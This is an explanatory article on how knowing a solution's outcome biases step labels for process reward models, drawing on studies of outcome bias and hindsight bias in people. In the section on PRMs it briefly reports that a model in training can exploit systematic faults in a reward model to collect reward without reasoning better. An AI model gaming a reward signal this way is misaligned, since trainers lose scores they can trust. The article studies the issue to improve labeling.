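# Outcome bias and hindsight bias in judging the quality of reasoning steps

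## What is a step label, and how can knowing the outcome distort it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually write out their working when they solve a mathematical or scientific problem. A *solution* consists of this working, which is divided into *steps*, and the final answer. A *step label* records a person's or a machine's judgment of whether one step is good. Developers use step labels to train and test models that check reasoning.

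Step labels are supposed to describe the reasoning, but the person or system producing them often has information about how the solution ended. Psychologists have found that people rate a decision as better thought out when it happened to turn out well (*outcome bias*), and that once people know a result, they think it was easier to foresee (*hindsight bias*). Both biases can affect step labels, and outcomes can also influence labels produced without a human judge.

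### Steps, labels and process reward models

What counts as one step depends partly on layout. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) treated every line of a solution as a step, including the last line with the answer. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench*, a test set of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first mistake. The team first split the solutions at blank lines, but some models inserted so many that the pieces were fragments, while others ran several arguments together. The team therefore had a language model divide the text again into logically complete steps.

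Definitions of a good step vary. PRM800K, OpenAI's collection of about 800,000 human step labels, comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). Its labelers rated each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also moves the solution forward, and every other step is negative. ProcessBench counts wrong calculations, invalid deductions and misused concepts as errors, along with missing justifications that affect the solution's validity. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), a study of physics solutions, is more lenient about missing justifications and does not count a plausible claim as an error merely because it lacks a proof. The same step could therefore pass in one dataset and fail in another even if no labeler is biased.

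Most of these projects look only for the first bad step. Suppose a solution computes x = 2 where x should be 3. The next lines may follow the rules of algebra but still use the wrong number, and Zheng and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether such lines are correct.

A *process reward model* (PRM) learns from step labels to score the steps of new solutions. Lightman and colleagues' PRM estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the score for the whole solution. Three steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give a score of 0.162, so one low probability gives the whole solution a low score. Developers use the scores to pick the best of many candidate solutions, or as a reward when they train the model that writes the solutions. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns only from whether final answers were right.

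Labels on final answers are much cheaper, since a program can compare each answer with the *reference answer*, which is supplied as correct. Developers want step labels as well, partly because most attempts at hard problems contain a mistake somewhere, and a label on the final answer doesn't show the model where. Lightman and colleagues think this explains why their PRM did better. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the solution it ranked highest out of 100 was right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for their ORM. The two models were trained on different data, but step labels also did better in a smaller comparison that used identical data.

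Checking only the final answer also misses cases of the *right answer with flawed reasoning*, where a solution's answer is correct but at least one step is invalid. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to grade-school problems contained an error, as did 51.8% of those in the hardest, Olympiad-level set. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) reports a similar gap for computer code, where a model predicted the final output of programs correctly 85.6% of the time but got only 63.5% of the intermediate values right. *GRACE* (2026), which tests whether reasoning stays faithful to a supplied text, reports the reverse proportion: 49.5% of the solutions with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer.

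Rewarding only final answers can reinforce flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. Uesato and colleagues found that training on steps and training on answers led to similar rates of wrong final answers on grade-school math problems. But among solutions with the right answer, 12.4% contained a mistake for the best model trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers, compared with 3.8% for the best step-based method. These figures are rough because the raters disagreed a good deal. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if both raters must find a mistake and rises to 22.8% if one is enough.

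*VeriGate* (2026) notes that a model in training can learn to exploit systematic faults in a PRM and collect reward without reasoning any better. A consistent bias in the step labels is therefore worse than random noise of the same size, because the model can exploit it.

### Two biases, two paths

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, show how the outcome of a decision can influence judgments of its quality. In one of their cases, a man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. People judging that decision have the same relevant information as the physician, but they also know whether the man lived.

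Baron and Hershey draw two paths from that extra fact to the rating:

```
outcome ------------------------------------> rating of the decision
outcome --> judged probability of outcome --> rating of the decision
```

Outcome bias is the upper path, where the judge accepts that the risk was 8% but still rates the decision lower because the man died. To isolate this path, Baron and Hershey told people the probabilities, and their ratings shifted with the outcome anyway. This shift counts as outcome bias only if the judge already has all the information relevant to the quality of the decision. If the physician knew something the judge doesn't, the death may be fair evidence that the choice was poor, and using it need not be a bias.

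Hindsight bias is the first arrow of the lower path. A judge who has heard that the man died comes to feel that death was more likely than it looked beforehand, or that the physician should have seen it coming. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; reprinted from 1975) showed that people who hear how an event ended give that ending a higher probability than people who do not. Fischhoff called this tendency "creeping determinism". The second arrow is the effect of that inflated probability on the rating, which it can lower. Baron and Hershey (1988) thought this effect likely but noted that nobody had yet shown it.

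*Hindsight Bias*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, splits the bias into three parts: distorted memory of what one used to think, beliefs about how likely the event really was, and beliefs about one's own ability to predict it. A grader who never made a prediction has none to misremember, so the other two parts matter more for step labels.

A written solution fits Baron and Hershey's condition rather well. The problem and the earlier steps settle whether a step is valid, and the final answer cannot change that. If a competent grader passes a bad step because the answer came out right, that is outcome bias in its plain form. (Graders who cannot follow the step are in a different position, since for them the answer may carry real information.)

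Hindsight bias distorts estimates of probability, and a grader who judges only whether a step is true and follows from earlier steps has no obvious need to make one. But many labels involve more than that. In PRM800K, a positive step has to make progress towards the solution. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to mark a step as a major mistake if it was incorrect, or if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing it. Both instructions require the grader to predict where a step will lead, and a grader who has already seen the solution fail will probably find the dead end more obvious than it was.

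### Two short solutions

A cinema has 15 rows of 12 seats, and 20 seats are broken. How many can people use? The correct working is 15 × 12 = 180 and 180 − 20 = 160. Here is a solution that gets there by accident:

1. Fifteen rows of 12 seats make 170 seats.
2. Ten seats are broken, so 170 − 10 seats are usable.
3. 170 − 10 = 160. The answer is 160.

The result of step 1 is ten seats too low. Step 2 misreads the problem and subtracts ten seats too few, so the two errors cancel. A careful grader marks step 1 as bad and, under the first-error rule, stops grading there.

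A grader swayed by the answer sees 160 and passes all three steps. With outcome bias, the grader may notice that 170 is off but let it go because the final answer is right. With hindsight bias, the grader feels that the solution was on course from the first line, although anyone who read only step 1 and then subtracted the 20 broken seats would have predicted 150. In both cases, the PRM's training data includes "fifteen twelves make 170" as an example of good reasoning.

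The opposite case is a sound solution that goes wrong at the very end:

1. Fifteen rows of 12 seats make 180 seats.
2. Twenty seats are broken, so 180 − 20 seats are usable.
3. 180 − 20 = 140. The answer is 140.

The correct labels for the three steps are good, good and bad. A grader who already knows that 140 is wrong looks for an error and may blame an earlier line, perhaps faulting step 2 for setting up the subtraction without doing it. The crudest form of this bias marks all three steps bad. Uesato and colleagues deliberately trained the ORM in their study on labels of this kind, giving every step the label of the final answer. On the cinema problem, that rule marks two false statements in the first solution as good and two correct steps in the second as bad.

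Real solutions sometimes reach the right answer by luck. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions and found 24 with a right answer and an error in the reasoning. One question asked what happens to a resonance frequency when a mute is placed on the bridge of a violin. The model argued that a different quantity, an amplitude, would fall, and so answered "down". The frequency also falls, because the mute adds mass, so the answer was right. Only two of the 24 solutions, including this one, had no valid argument behind the answer. In the others, the model had repaired or abandoned the faulty passage, or the error was in a side remark or was too small to change the result. The cinema solution is therefore an extreme case among flawed solutions with right answers. A grader who passes such a solution will more often be overlooking an error that didn't affect the answer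 than accepting a lucky result, although the step label is wrong in both cases.

### Three routes from the outcome to the label

Outcomes get into step labels in three ways:

1. The grader recognizes that the solution's answer is right or wrong.
2. Someone hands the grader a reference answer.
3. A program computes the label from how often continuations of the step reach the reference answer.

It is hardest to prevent graders from recognizing the outcome themselves. In *answer-blind grading*, the grader doesn't see the reference answer, but a person or a model can still multiply 15 by 12 or remember a well-known problem. Graders can also guess the outcome from the mix of solutions. In the phase that produced most of PRM800K, OpenAI deliberately picked convincing solutions with wrong answers, and only 13.2% of the solutions reached the correct answer. A labeler who noticed this pattern could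 expect a mistake before reading the solution.

Researchers commonly give labelers the reference answer, and they have sensible reasons for doing so. The labelers for PRM800K saw the correct final answer, which Lightman and colleagues thought would help them clear up their own misunderstandings. They did not see a worked solution, which might have biased them towards one method. Uesato and colleagues did show their annotators a worked solution, as did the ProcessBench team. The ProcessBench annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics but still hesitated over Olympiad problems when they were unsure of the right approach. The team told them to check every step regardless.

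AI graders can also be given the correct answer. In *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a language model has it while sorting the steps of solutions that reached that answer into categories.

Computed labels need no grader. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method in which a model called the *completer* continues the solution many times from a given step. Each continuation is a *rollout*, and the share of rollouts that reach the reference answer is the *rollout label*, also known as a Monte Carlo label. This label is calculated entirely from outcomes, with no psychological process involved.

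Whether that distorts the label depends on what the label is meant to measure. The *validity* of a step is whether it is true and follows from the problem and earlier steps. The *value* of a step is the probability that a given model, continuing from there, reaches the right final answer.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reserves the name process reward model (PRM) for models that judge validity and calls the others value models. But some researchers define PRMs by value, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) mentions. Problems arise when developers confuse value with validity. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a rollout label reflects the success of what comes after a step, not the correctness of the step itself.

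In the first cinema solution, a wrong step can get a good label. A completer that starts after step 1 and uses the 170 will subtract 20, answer 150 and fail, so step 1 correctly gets a bad label. A completer that starts after step 2 only has to calculate 170 − 10, so it reaches the correct answer, 160, nearly every time, and the misreading in step 2 gets a good label. A stronger completer might recalculate 15 × 12 as 180 and finish correctly from step 1 as well. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) classes such rescues as false positives, and a sound step followed by a later blunder as a false negative. The label on "fifteen rows of 12 seats make 170 seats" would then depend on which completer the developer used.

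## How much do outcomes change people's ratings of a decision?

In the heart operation case, changing only the outcome moved the average rating of the physician's decision by almost one point on a seven-point scale. Baron and Hershey found similar shifts in four more experiments, and later researchers have found them in larger samples and among doctors. The effect is easy to reproduce, but its size varies a lot between cases, and in a few it is absent.

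### The medical cases

In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey had 20 University of Pennsylvania students rate 15 medical decisions. The scale ran from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable), and 0 meant that the decision and its opposite were equally good. Baron and Hershey told the students to rate the decision itself and the quality of the thinking behind it. A physician's decision to perform a heart operation with an 8% risk of death scored 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died.

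Across seven matched pairs of cases, decisions that ended well scored 0.70 points higher than identical decisions that ended badly. Students gave both versions the same score in 46% of the comparisons, rated the success higher in 44%, and rated the failure higher in 9%. Each student saw both versions of every pair, spaced well apart, and many said they remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the design probably understates the effect. The ratings showed no bias in one pair, which was about whether a physician should have ordered a test too inaccurate to change the treatment. They were 1.15 when the patient was cured and 1.20 when he was not.

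When asked after the experiment whether outcomes should count, seven of the last eight students said no and one was unsure, yet the ratings of those seven showed a clear outcome bias. Four of the eight also said they had not considered outcomes, but they rated the successes 0.29 to 1.43 points higher. Eight people are too few to establish how common this is, but their answers and ratings show that a rater's sincere denial is poor evidence of an unbiased rating.

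### Gambles, and the option not taken

People rating a decision in a medical story can never be sure they have all the facts, so Baron and Hershey also had 40 people rate simple choices about money, on a scale from −30 to 30. They told the raters that a fair roulette wheel settled every chance outcome and that the person choosing knew nothing the raters didn't. In one set of cases, a man picks either a certain $200 or an 80% chance of $300.

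| His choice | What the wheel did | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| The certain $200 | The gamble would have paid nothing | 15.1 |
| The certain $200 | The gamble would have paid $300 | 9.3 |

The gamble is worth $240 on average but may pay nothing, so reasonable people can disagree about whether to take it. The result of the spin has no bearing on that question, but raters on average approved of the gamble after a win and disapproved after a loss. Over the four pairs of this kind, winning added 9.91 points.

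In the last two rows of the table, the man goes home with $200 both times, but raters marked him down in one because the option he turned down would have paid more. Across all such pairs, the result of the untaken option shifted ratings by 5.03 points, about half as much as an actual win or loss did.

### Could the raters have had good reasons?

Baron and Hershey designed much of their work to rule out legitimate reasons for counting the outcome.

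The bias also appeared in the surgical cases where the patient made the choice, although it was smaller (0.48 points, against 0.80 for the cases with physicians). A physician might have had private knowledge about the patient, but private knowledge is less plausible when the patient chooses, and even less plausible with a roulette wheel.

Some people in a pilot study suggested that a death might also reflect badly on the surgeon's skill. The fourth experiment therefore separated the decision from the operation. Its 29 participants were told that hospital staff carried out the procedure, that the physician who made the decision had no control over which staff did so, and that there was no further relevant information to discover.

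People often call a decision bad when they only mean that it ended badly, and a rater might have taken the question that way. In the fourth experiment, participants also had to predict how competent the physician would be in future, on a scale from 0 to 100, as if patients would use the prediction to choose a doctor. At the end they wrote down whether they thought outcomes should count. Baron and Hershey kept only the decision and competence ratings of participants who answered no.

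The bias persisted despite all of this, but it was small. Good outcomes added 2.90 points to the rating of the decision, on a 60-point scale, and 3.41 points to predicted competence. People who showed a large bias on one measure tended to show it on the other (correlation 0.85). Many participants admitted at the end that the outcome had influenced them, and most of these said they had not thought much about its role until they saw the questions.

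People who see the same case twice with different endings may conclude that the experimenter wants the ending to matter, so in the fifth experiment each participant saw only one ending. The participants, 111 students in Baron's course on thinking and decision making, imagined another student choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of them both. A red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. The other student chose one deck for the first draw and the other deck for the second, and the pair either won both times or lost both times. Before and after reading this, participants stated how much they would pay, or want to be paid, to let the other student make two more choices.

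Most people did not change their minds. Those who did mostly became more willing after the other student won and less willing after a loss. When the other student had started with the mystery deck and won, 13 people became more willing and one became less willing. When that student had lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. The pattern was the same, with smaller numbers, when the student had started with the ordinary deck.

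The order of the decks also gave participants a better basis than luck for judging the students. A red card from the mystery deck suggests that it holds more red cards than one would have guessed, so a student who has just won with it has a reason to stay, while one who has just lost with it has a reason to switch. Both students switched, so the loser made the better choice, but participants still trusted the winner more.

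Baron and Hershey acknowledge that, even with these controls, judges may not believe what the instructions say about the decision maker's information and may treat the outcome as a hint about hidden facts. They argue that the resulting judgment would still be biased unless the judge had a good reason for the disbelief.

### Why would outcomes matter to people who know the odds?

Baron and Hershey proposed three causes of outcome bias. The simplest is that people overlearn the rule of judging decisions by their results. In ordinary life we seldom know what a decision maker knew, so results are often the best evidence we have, and people may keep relying on them even when they are told what the decision maker knew.

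Another possibility is that people treat luck as a personal trait, as though some decision makers had a knack for choosing the option that would turn out well. The experiments did not test this directly, but a few participants expressed the idea. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions." These participants thought that outcomes should count, so their reasoning may not be typical of those who thought they shouldn't, though Baron and Hershey suspect that the same ideas influenced both groups.

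The remaining proposal is that the outcome draws raters' attention to certain arguments. A patient's death during surgery brings to mind the risk of death, which was already an argument against operating. That argument may still stand out when a rater tries to weigh all the arguments afresh.

Attention is the only cause of the bias that Baron and Hershey tested. In their second experiment, 41 people rated decisions about surgery and about a cancer test, then rated the importance of specific reasons for and against each choice. One reason for surgery was that it might succeed, which would be better than ten more years of pain. If attention explains the bias, people should rate the reasons in favor as more important after a success and less important after a failure.

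The outcome changed the weight people gave to the reasons when a physician had decided on the surgery, but not when the patient had made the same decision or in the cases about the cancer test. Yet it shifted ratings of the decisions in all three groups, by between 3.5 and 5 points on the 60-point scale. Results for the gambles were also mixed. The weight of the reasons changed with an actual win or loss, but not with the result of the option not chosen. Baron and Hershey could not explain why the physician and patient cases differed, and they concluded that attention accounts for at most part of the bias.

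Even the positive results are open to another interpretation. Participants rated the decision before the reasons, so some may have rated the reasons to match their rating of the decision.

### A larger replication

Twenty students are a small sample for such a widely cited effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 online participants. They registered their main hypotheses and exclusion rules in advance. Each participant read only one version of the story, in which either the physician or the patient chose the operation and it either succeeded or failed.

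People rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure, on the original scale from −3 to 3. Cohen's *d*, the usual measure of effect size, divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual ratings. It was 1.10 when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in the original experiment.

Effect sizes from the two designs are hard to compare, so this result does not show that the true effect is twice as large as the original study found. People who see only one version have no earlier answer to repeat. Participants in the replication also had to answer a question about whether the operation had succeeded before they could rate anything, which Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge may have drawn their attention to the outcome. The replication used one story, while the original experiment used several.

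The two samples differed sharply on whether outcomes *should* matter. In the replication, only 44 people said that they definitely or probably should not take the outcome into account, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes." Some people may have been thinking of possible outcomes, which any decision maker ought to consider. Those 44 people still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), although the size of that gap is very uncertain with so few people. This supports the original finding that outcomes influence even people who think they shouldn't, but most people in the replication apparently thought outcomes should count. A grader recruited from the general public might therefore count the outcome deliberately.

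Participants also explained their ratings in writing, and only 16.5% gave the outcome as a reason. Others raised ethical objections, mostly that the patient, not the physician, should have made the choice. Among people who read about a physician's decision, 29 raised an ethical concern when the operation had failed and 16 when it had succeeded, although the physician had made the choice in both versions. That difference fits the attention account fairly well, since a bad outcome seems to have led people to look for faults that the decision had regardless of how it turned out.

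Aiyer and colleagues added their own questions. They expected people to hold the decision maker more responsible after a failure, but responsibility ratings were higher after a success (6.01 against 5.51 out of 7). People who read about a success were also more likely to think that most others would have chosen the operation. In an exploratory analysis, this belief accounted for roughly 15% of the outcome bias.

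### Do bad outcomes lower ratings, or do good ones raise them?

In both the original experiment and the replication, everyone who rated the heart decision was told the outcome. The gap between 0.85 and −0.05 might therefore reflect unfair blame for the bad outcome, unearned credit for the good one, or both.

In *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*, Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues (2019) added the missing condition, in which no outcome was given. They asked 46 parents of young children to rate four decisions by other parents, each of whom had gone against the advice of an authority figure. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 2.58 with a bad outcome, 3.44 with no outcome and 4.19 with a good one. Overall, a bad outcome lowered ratings about as much as a good one raised them (0.86 and 0.75 points).

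The relative effects of good and bad outcomes varied by decision. For the decisions about car sickness and starting school, the bad outcome lowered ratings by more than a point, while the good outcome raised them by about half a point, which was not statistically significant. For the decision about recreational sports, the good outcome had about twice the effect of the bad one. Parents rated the last decision, to refuse a vaccination, close to the bottom of the scale even when they weren't told the outcome, and only the good outcome changed ratings significantly.

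A study of doctors shows a similar pattern. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) asked 191 Dutch physicians, most of them in emergency medicine, to judge the care in four cases (*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*). Each physician read a randomly assigned version of each case, with a good outcome, a bad outcome or no stated outcome. The cases came from an earlier American study and ranged from excellent to poor care. The table shows the share of physicians who called the care adequate in three of the four cases.

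| Case and intended quality of care | Bad outcome | No outcome | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma (below average) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the abdominal pain case, most physicians approved of the care when they did not know the result, so a good outcome could add little, while a bad one cut approval almost in half. In the chest pain case, hardly any physicians approved without knowing the result, and the good outcome raised approval. These estimates are rough, and the ranges of uncertainty around 8% and 24% overlap slightly. The fourth case, a headache with excellent care, showed no significant difference. Plaum and colleagues suggest that physicians recognized that its bad outcome was rare, whichever ending they read.

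Whether an outcome mainly adds blame or credit therefore seems to depend on how people would have judged the decision without knowing the outcome. If graders of written solutions behave the same way, they would mainly be at risk of mislabeling sound steps when the final answer is wrong and flawed steps when it is right. Hindsight bias may also have contributed to the Dutch figures, because except in the headache case, physicians who read about a bad outcome also gave higher estimates of how likely it had been.

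### Experts and real stakes

Professional knowledge doesn't seem to protect people much from outcome bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 practicing anesthesiologists 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that differed only in the severity of the injury. If the real patient had recovered, the patient in the second version suffered permanent harm, and vice versa. Each reviewer saw only one version of a case, according to Cooper in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*.

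Changing a case's outcome from temporary to permanent injury lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points. Because the effect ran in both directions, it can't be due to worse care in the cases that really had ended in permanent injury. The link between severity and harsher ratings was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

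These shifts are large, but the study rules out explanations other than bias less thoroughly than an experiment with a roulette wheel does. The anesthesiologists judged written cases by their own standards of prudent practice, and some may have taken a permanent injury as a sign of something the description left out.

Training in safety may weaken the effect. *Investigators are human too* (Lea, Budworth and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings from 212 people, who were members of the public, healthcare staff or experts in patient safety. Each read about three hospital incidents and the findings of an investigation. Average ratings of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 out of 5 when the patient suffered little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died, and the effect was weaker among the experts. Ratings of how avoidable the incident was stayed at about 4 regardless of the harm. Responsibility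 ratings also may not reflect how people judge the reasoning, because people can reasonably hold someone more accountable for worse consequences without thinking that the person reasoned any worse.

In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015) studied when professional basketball coaches, whose decisions have real consequences, change their strategy. A team that loses narrowly has played about as well as one that wins narrowly, so a coach can learn very little from a close result. But *The Blame Game*, a Behavioral Scientist article that Price co-wrote, reports that in data from more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Coaches also made more changes after losses they should have expected, and after losses due to factors outside the team's control.

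This extends the laboratory work, because the coaches were reacting to the results of their own choices, while Baron and Hershey studied only judgments of other people's choices. The coaches' motive is harder to establish, because a coach whose employers judge by results may change the line-up to satisfy them without thinking the old one was a mistake.

Academic peer review is closer to grading arguments. Aiyer and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Emerson and colleagues in which reviewers received one of two invented manuscripts, identical except for their results. Reviewers were more likely to recommend publication when the results were positive. Some of that preference may reflect a view that positive findings are more useful to readers, rather than a belief that the study was better done.

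The closest parallel to labeling the steps of a solution comes from medical training. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, asked 62 supervisors in the Netherlands to grade the diagnostic reasoning of trainee doctors in six invented cases. Each case had two versions, in which the trainee made the same mistake but the patient's outcome differed. In one case, a patient is short of breath, and the trainee assumes pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics without considering a blood clot in the lung. In the first version, the patient has pneumonia and recovers, so the trainee reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. In the second, the patient has a clot and gets worse.

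Supervisors gave the same reasoning an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the diagnosis turned out to be right and 5.25 when it turned out to be wrong. The pass mark in the Dutch system is 6, so the average grade was a pass only when the diagnosis was right.

The supervisors' written comments gave little sign of this. About 97% of their points were about the diagnostic process, and hardly any mentioned the outcome. The bad outcome increased the number of criticisms per case from 1.80 to 2.35 but did not change the amount of praise. The objections to the trainee's reasoning were specific and relevant, and a reader could not have told from them that the supervisor would have made fewer had the patient recovered. The supervisors also scored each case again after writing their comments, and the gap in scores between the two versions of the case stayed the same.

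## How does knowing the result change what seems to have been foreseeable?

A supervisor who learns that a trainee's patient had a clot in the lung might lower the trainee's grade simply because the case ended badly. The supervisor might also come to feel that the clot was easy to suspect from the start. This feeling is hindsight bias, which psychologists usually measure by asking people for probabilities instead of grades.

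### Fischhoff's experiments

In 1814 the British rulers of India went to war with the Gurkas of Nepal. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on the campaign. It described the Gurkas as few in number but brave and on ground that suited them, and the British commanders as used to fighting on the plains. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence presenting an ending as the true one, but each group got a different ending, so three of the four received a false report. Every student then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to the four possible endings.

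| Ending | Average probability, no ending reported | Average probability, this ending reported |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. These gave 24 comparisons like the four in the table. In every one, people gave an ending a higher probability if they had been told it happened. The increase ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8. The report roughly doubled the odds people gave an ending, with the largest effect on endings that had seemed unlikely. Only 2.1% of people called the reported ending certain.

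The reports also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students rated the relevance of each detail in the passage on a seven-point scale. The detail that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 5.78 among students who believed the British had won, 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkas had won, and 4.28 among those who did not know the outcome.

Raising a probability after hearing the result isn't always a mistake. Fischhoff concedes that someone who hears of a Gurka victory may have learned something real about such wars. In his other two experiments, he asked questions for which this explanation is less plausible. In one, 80 students read an ending and were told to answer as if they hadn't known it. They still gave that ending an average of 9.2 points more than students who didn't know it, which was not statistically different from the original 10.8.

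In the last experiment, 94 students guessed how students at other universities, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending themselves guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not. The real result of the war has no bearing on what other people thought. The students who had read an ending apparently assumed that others would have seen what they themselves saw only because they knew the result.

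Shortly before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their predictions. They remembered the probabilities they had given as higher than they actually were for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

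Psychologists call this the memory design, because people try to recall an earlier judgment. Fischhoff's experiments used the hypothetical design, in which an informed group, who know the outcome, answer as if they didn't, and researchers compare their answers with those of a group that never knew. A grader who knows that a solution failed before reading it is like someone in the informed group, because the grader has no earlier judgment to recall.

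### What produces the three components?

In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) call the three components of hindsight bias memory distortion (misremembering what one predicted), inevitability (believing that the result was bound to come about) and foreseeability (believing that one could have predicted it). They propose mostly separate causes for the three, but describe the evidence for separating them as sparse.

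Memory distortion begins when people can't retrieve an earlier estimate and rebuild it from what they know now. Roese and Vohs think it matters more that people merge new information with old. Learning the result brings to mind the information that fits it and not the rest. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes an experiment by Groß and colleagues (2023) that supports this account. People misremembered their estimates for some objects even when they had learned only the true values of *other* objects in the same domain. They hadn't been told the correct answers for the objects they misremembered, so they can't simply have mistaken those answers for their own.

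Explaining a result makes it seem inevitable. The better the explanation connects the earlier facts to the result, the stronger the hindsight bias. A surprising result can also strengthen the bias, but only if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. Merely imagining a different result tends to weaken the bias, but a thought such as "if she had trained harder, she would have won" can strengthen it because it supplies a cause for the defeat.

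How foreseeable a result seems depends partly on how easy it feels to explain. In several experiments, people who had to produce two explanations for what happened showed more hindsight bias than people who had to produce ten. Ten explanations are harder to find, and people took the difficulty as a sign that the result had been hard to predict. The difference disappeared when experimenters led people to attribute the difficulty to something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room. Results also seem more foreseeable partly because people like to see the world as orderly and themselves as perceptive.

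Inevitability is the main danger for someone deciding whether a step was a mistake when it was taken. A grader who sees the wrong answer as the natural consequence of step 3 will probably judge step 3 more harshly. Foreseeability matters too. Roese and Vohs define it as a belief about one's own ability to predict, but people readily extend that belief to others, as the students did in Fischhoff's last experiment. A grader who does this and believes they would have seen the error coming will conclude that the solver should have seen it too.

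### How large is the effect, and when does it shrink?

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small average correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it likely. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and reported an average Cohen's *d* of 0.39. The two effects are similar in size, because a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35 when the groups are the same size.

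If people's estimates follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.39 means that about 65% of those who know the outcome rate it as more likely than the average uninformed person does. With no bias, the share would be 50%. In Fischhoff's first experiment it was slightly over 70%.

Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) very closely replicated the experiment in which students tried to answer as if they didn't know the ending. They found an average *d* of 0.60 with 890 participants, according to *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's public record of replications. They also repeated a later experiment on judgments about the future, with 608 participants, and FORRT lists a *d* of 0.40 for that replication.

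But Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preprint also titled *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no difference between informed and uninformed judgments. FORRT lists another failed replication, by Pinto (2024). It may not be independent, since both projects also looked at symptoms of depression and report the null result in almost the same words. The result of Fischhoff's experiment is therefore less secure than hindsight bias in general, which many other tasks support.

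Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found unusually large hindsight bias for "almanac" questions, which ask for facts such as the distance between two cities. They also found less bias among people familiar with the task. However, Roese and Vohs report that Guilbault and colleagues found no relation between expertise and bias when they used a stricter definition of expertise, so expert graders may not be less biased.

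Hindsight bias can shrink when people have a stake in the result. After a setback they could have controlled, such as a failure at work, people tend to say they could never have seen it coming, which spares them some blame. Bystanders don't have this motive to avoid blame. Israelis who had supported Benjamin Netanyahu in the 1999 election showed more hindsight bias about his defeat than his opponents did, and Roese and Vohs suggest that people in this position gain self-esteem by claiming to have known. Graders are bystanders to the solutions they mark, so they would seldom have a motive to avoid blame.

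### Reviewing a record after the result is known

Hospitals regularly ask doctors to read the notes on a closed case and judge whether the care was good enough. Banham-Hall and Stevens (2019) asked 93 doctors to do this for three invented cases, in a study that the emergency-medicine blog St Emlyn's describes in *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*. For each case, the researchers randomly told each doctor that the patient had either recovered fully or died shortly after leaving hospital. The doctors then scored the care before discharge from 1 to 5.

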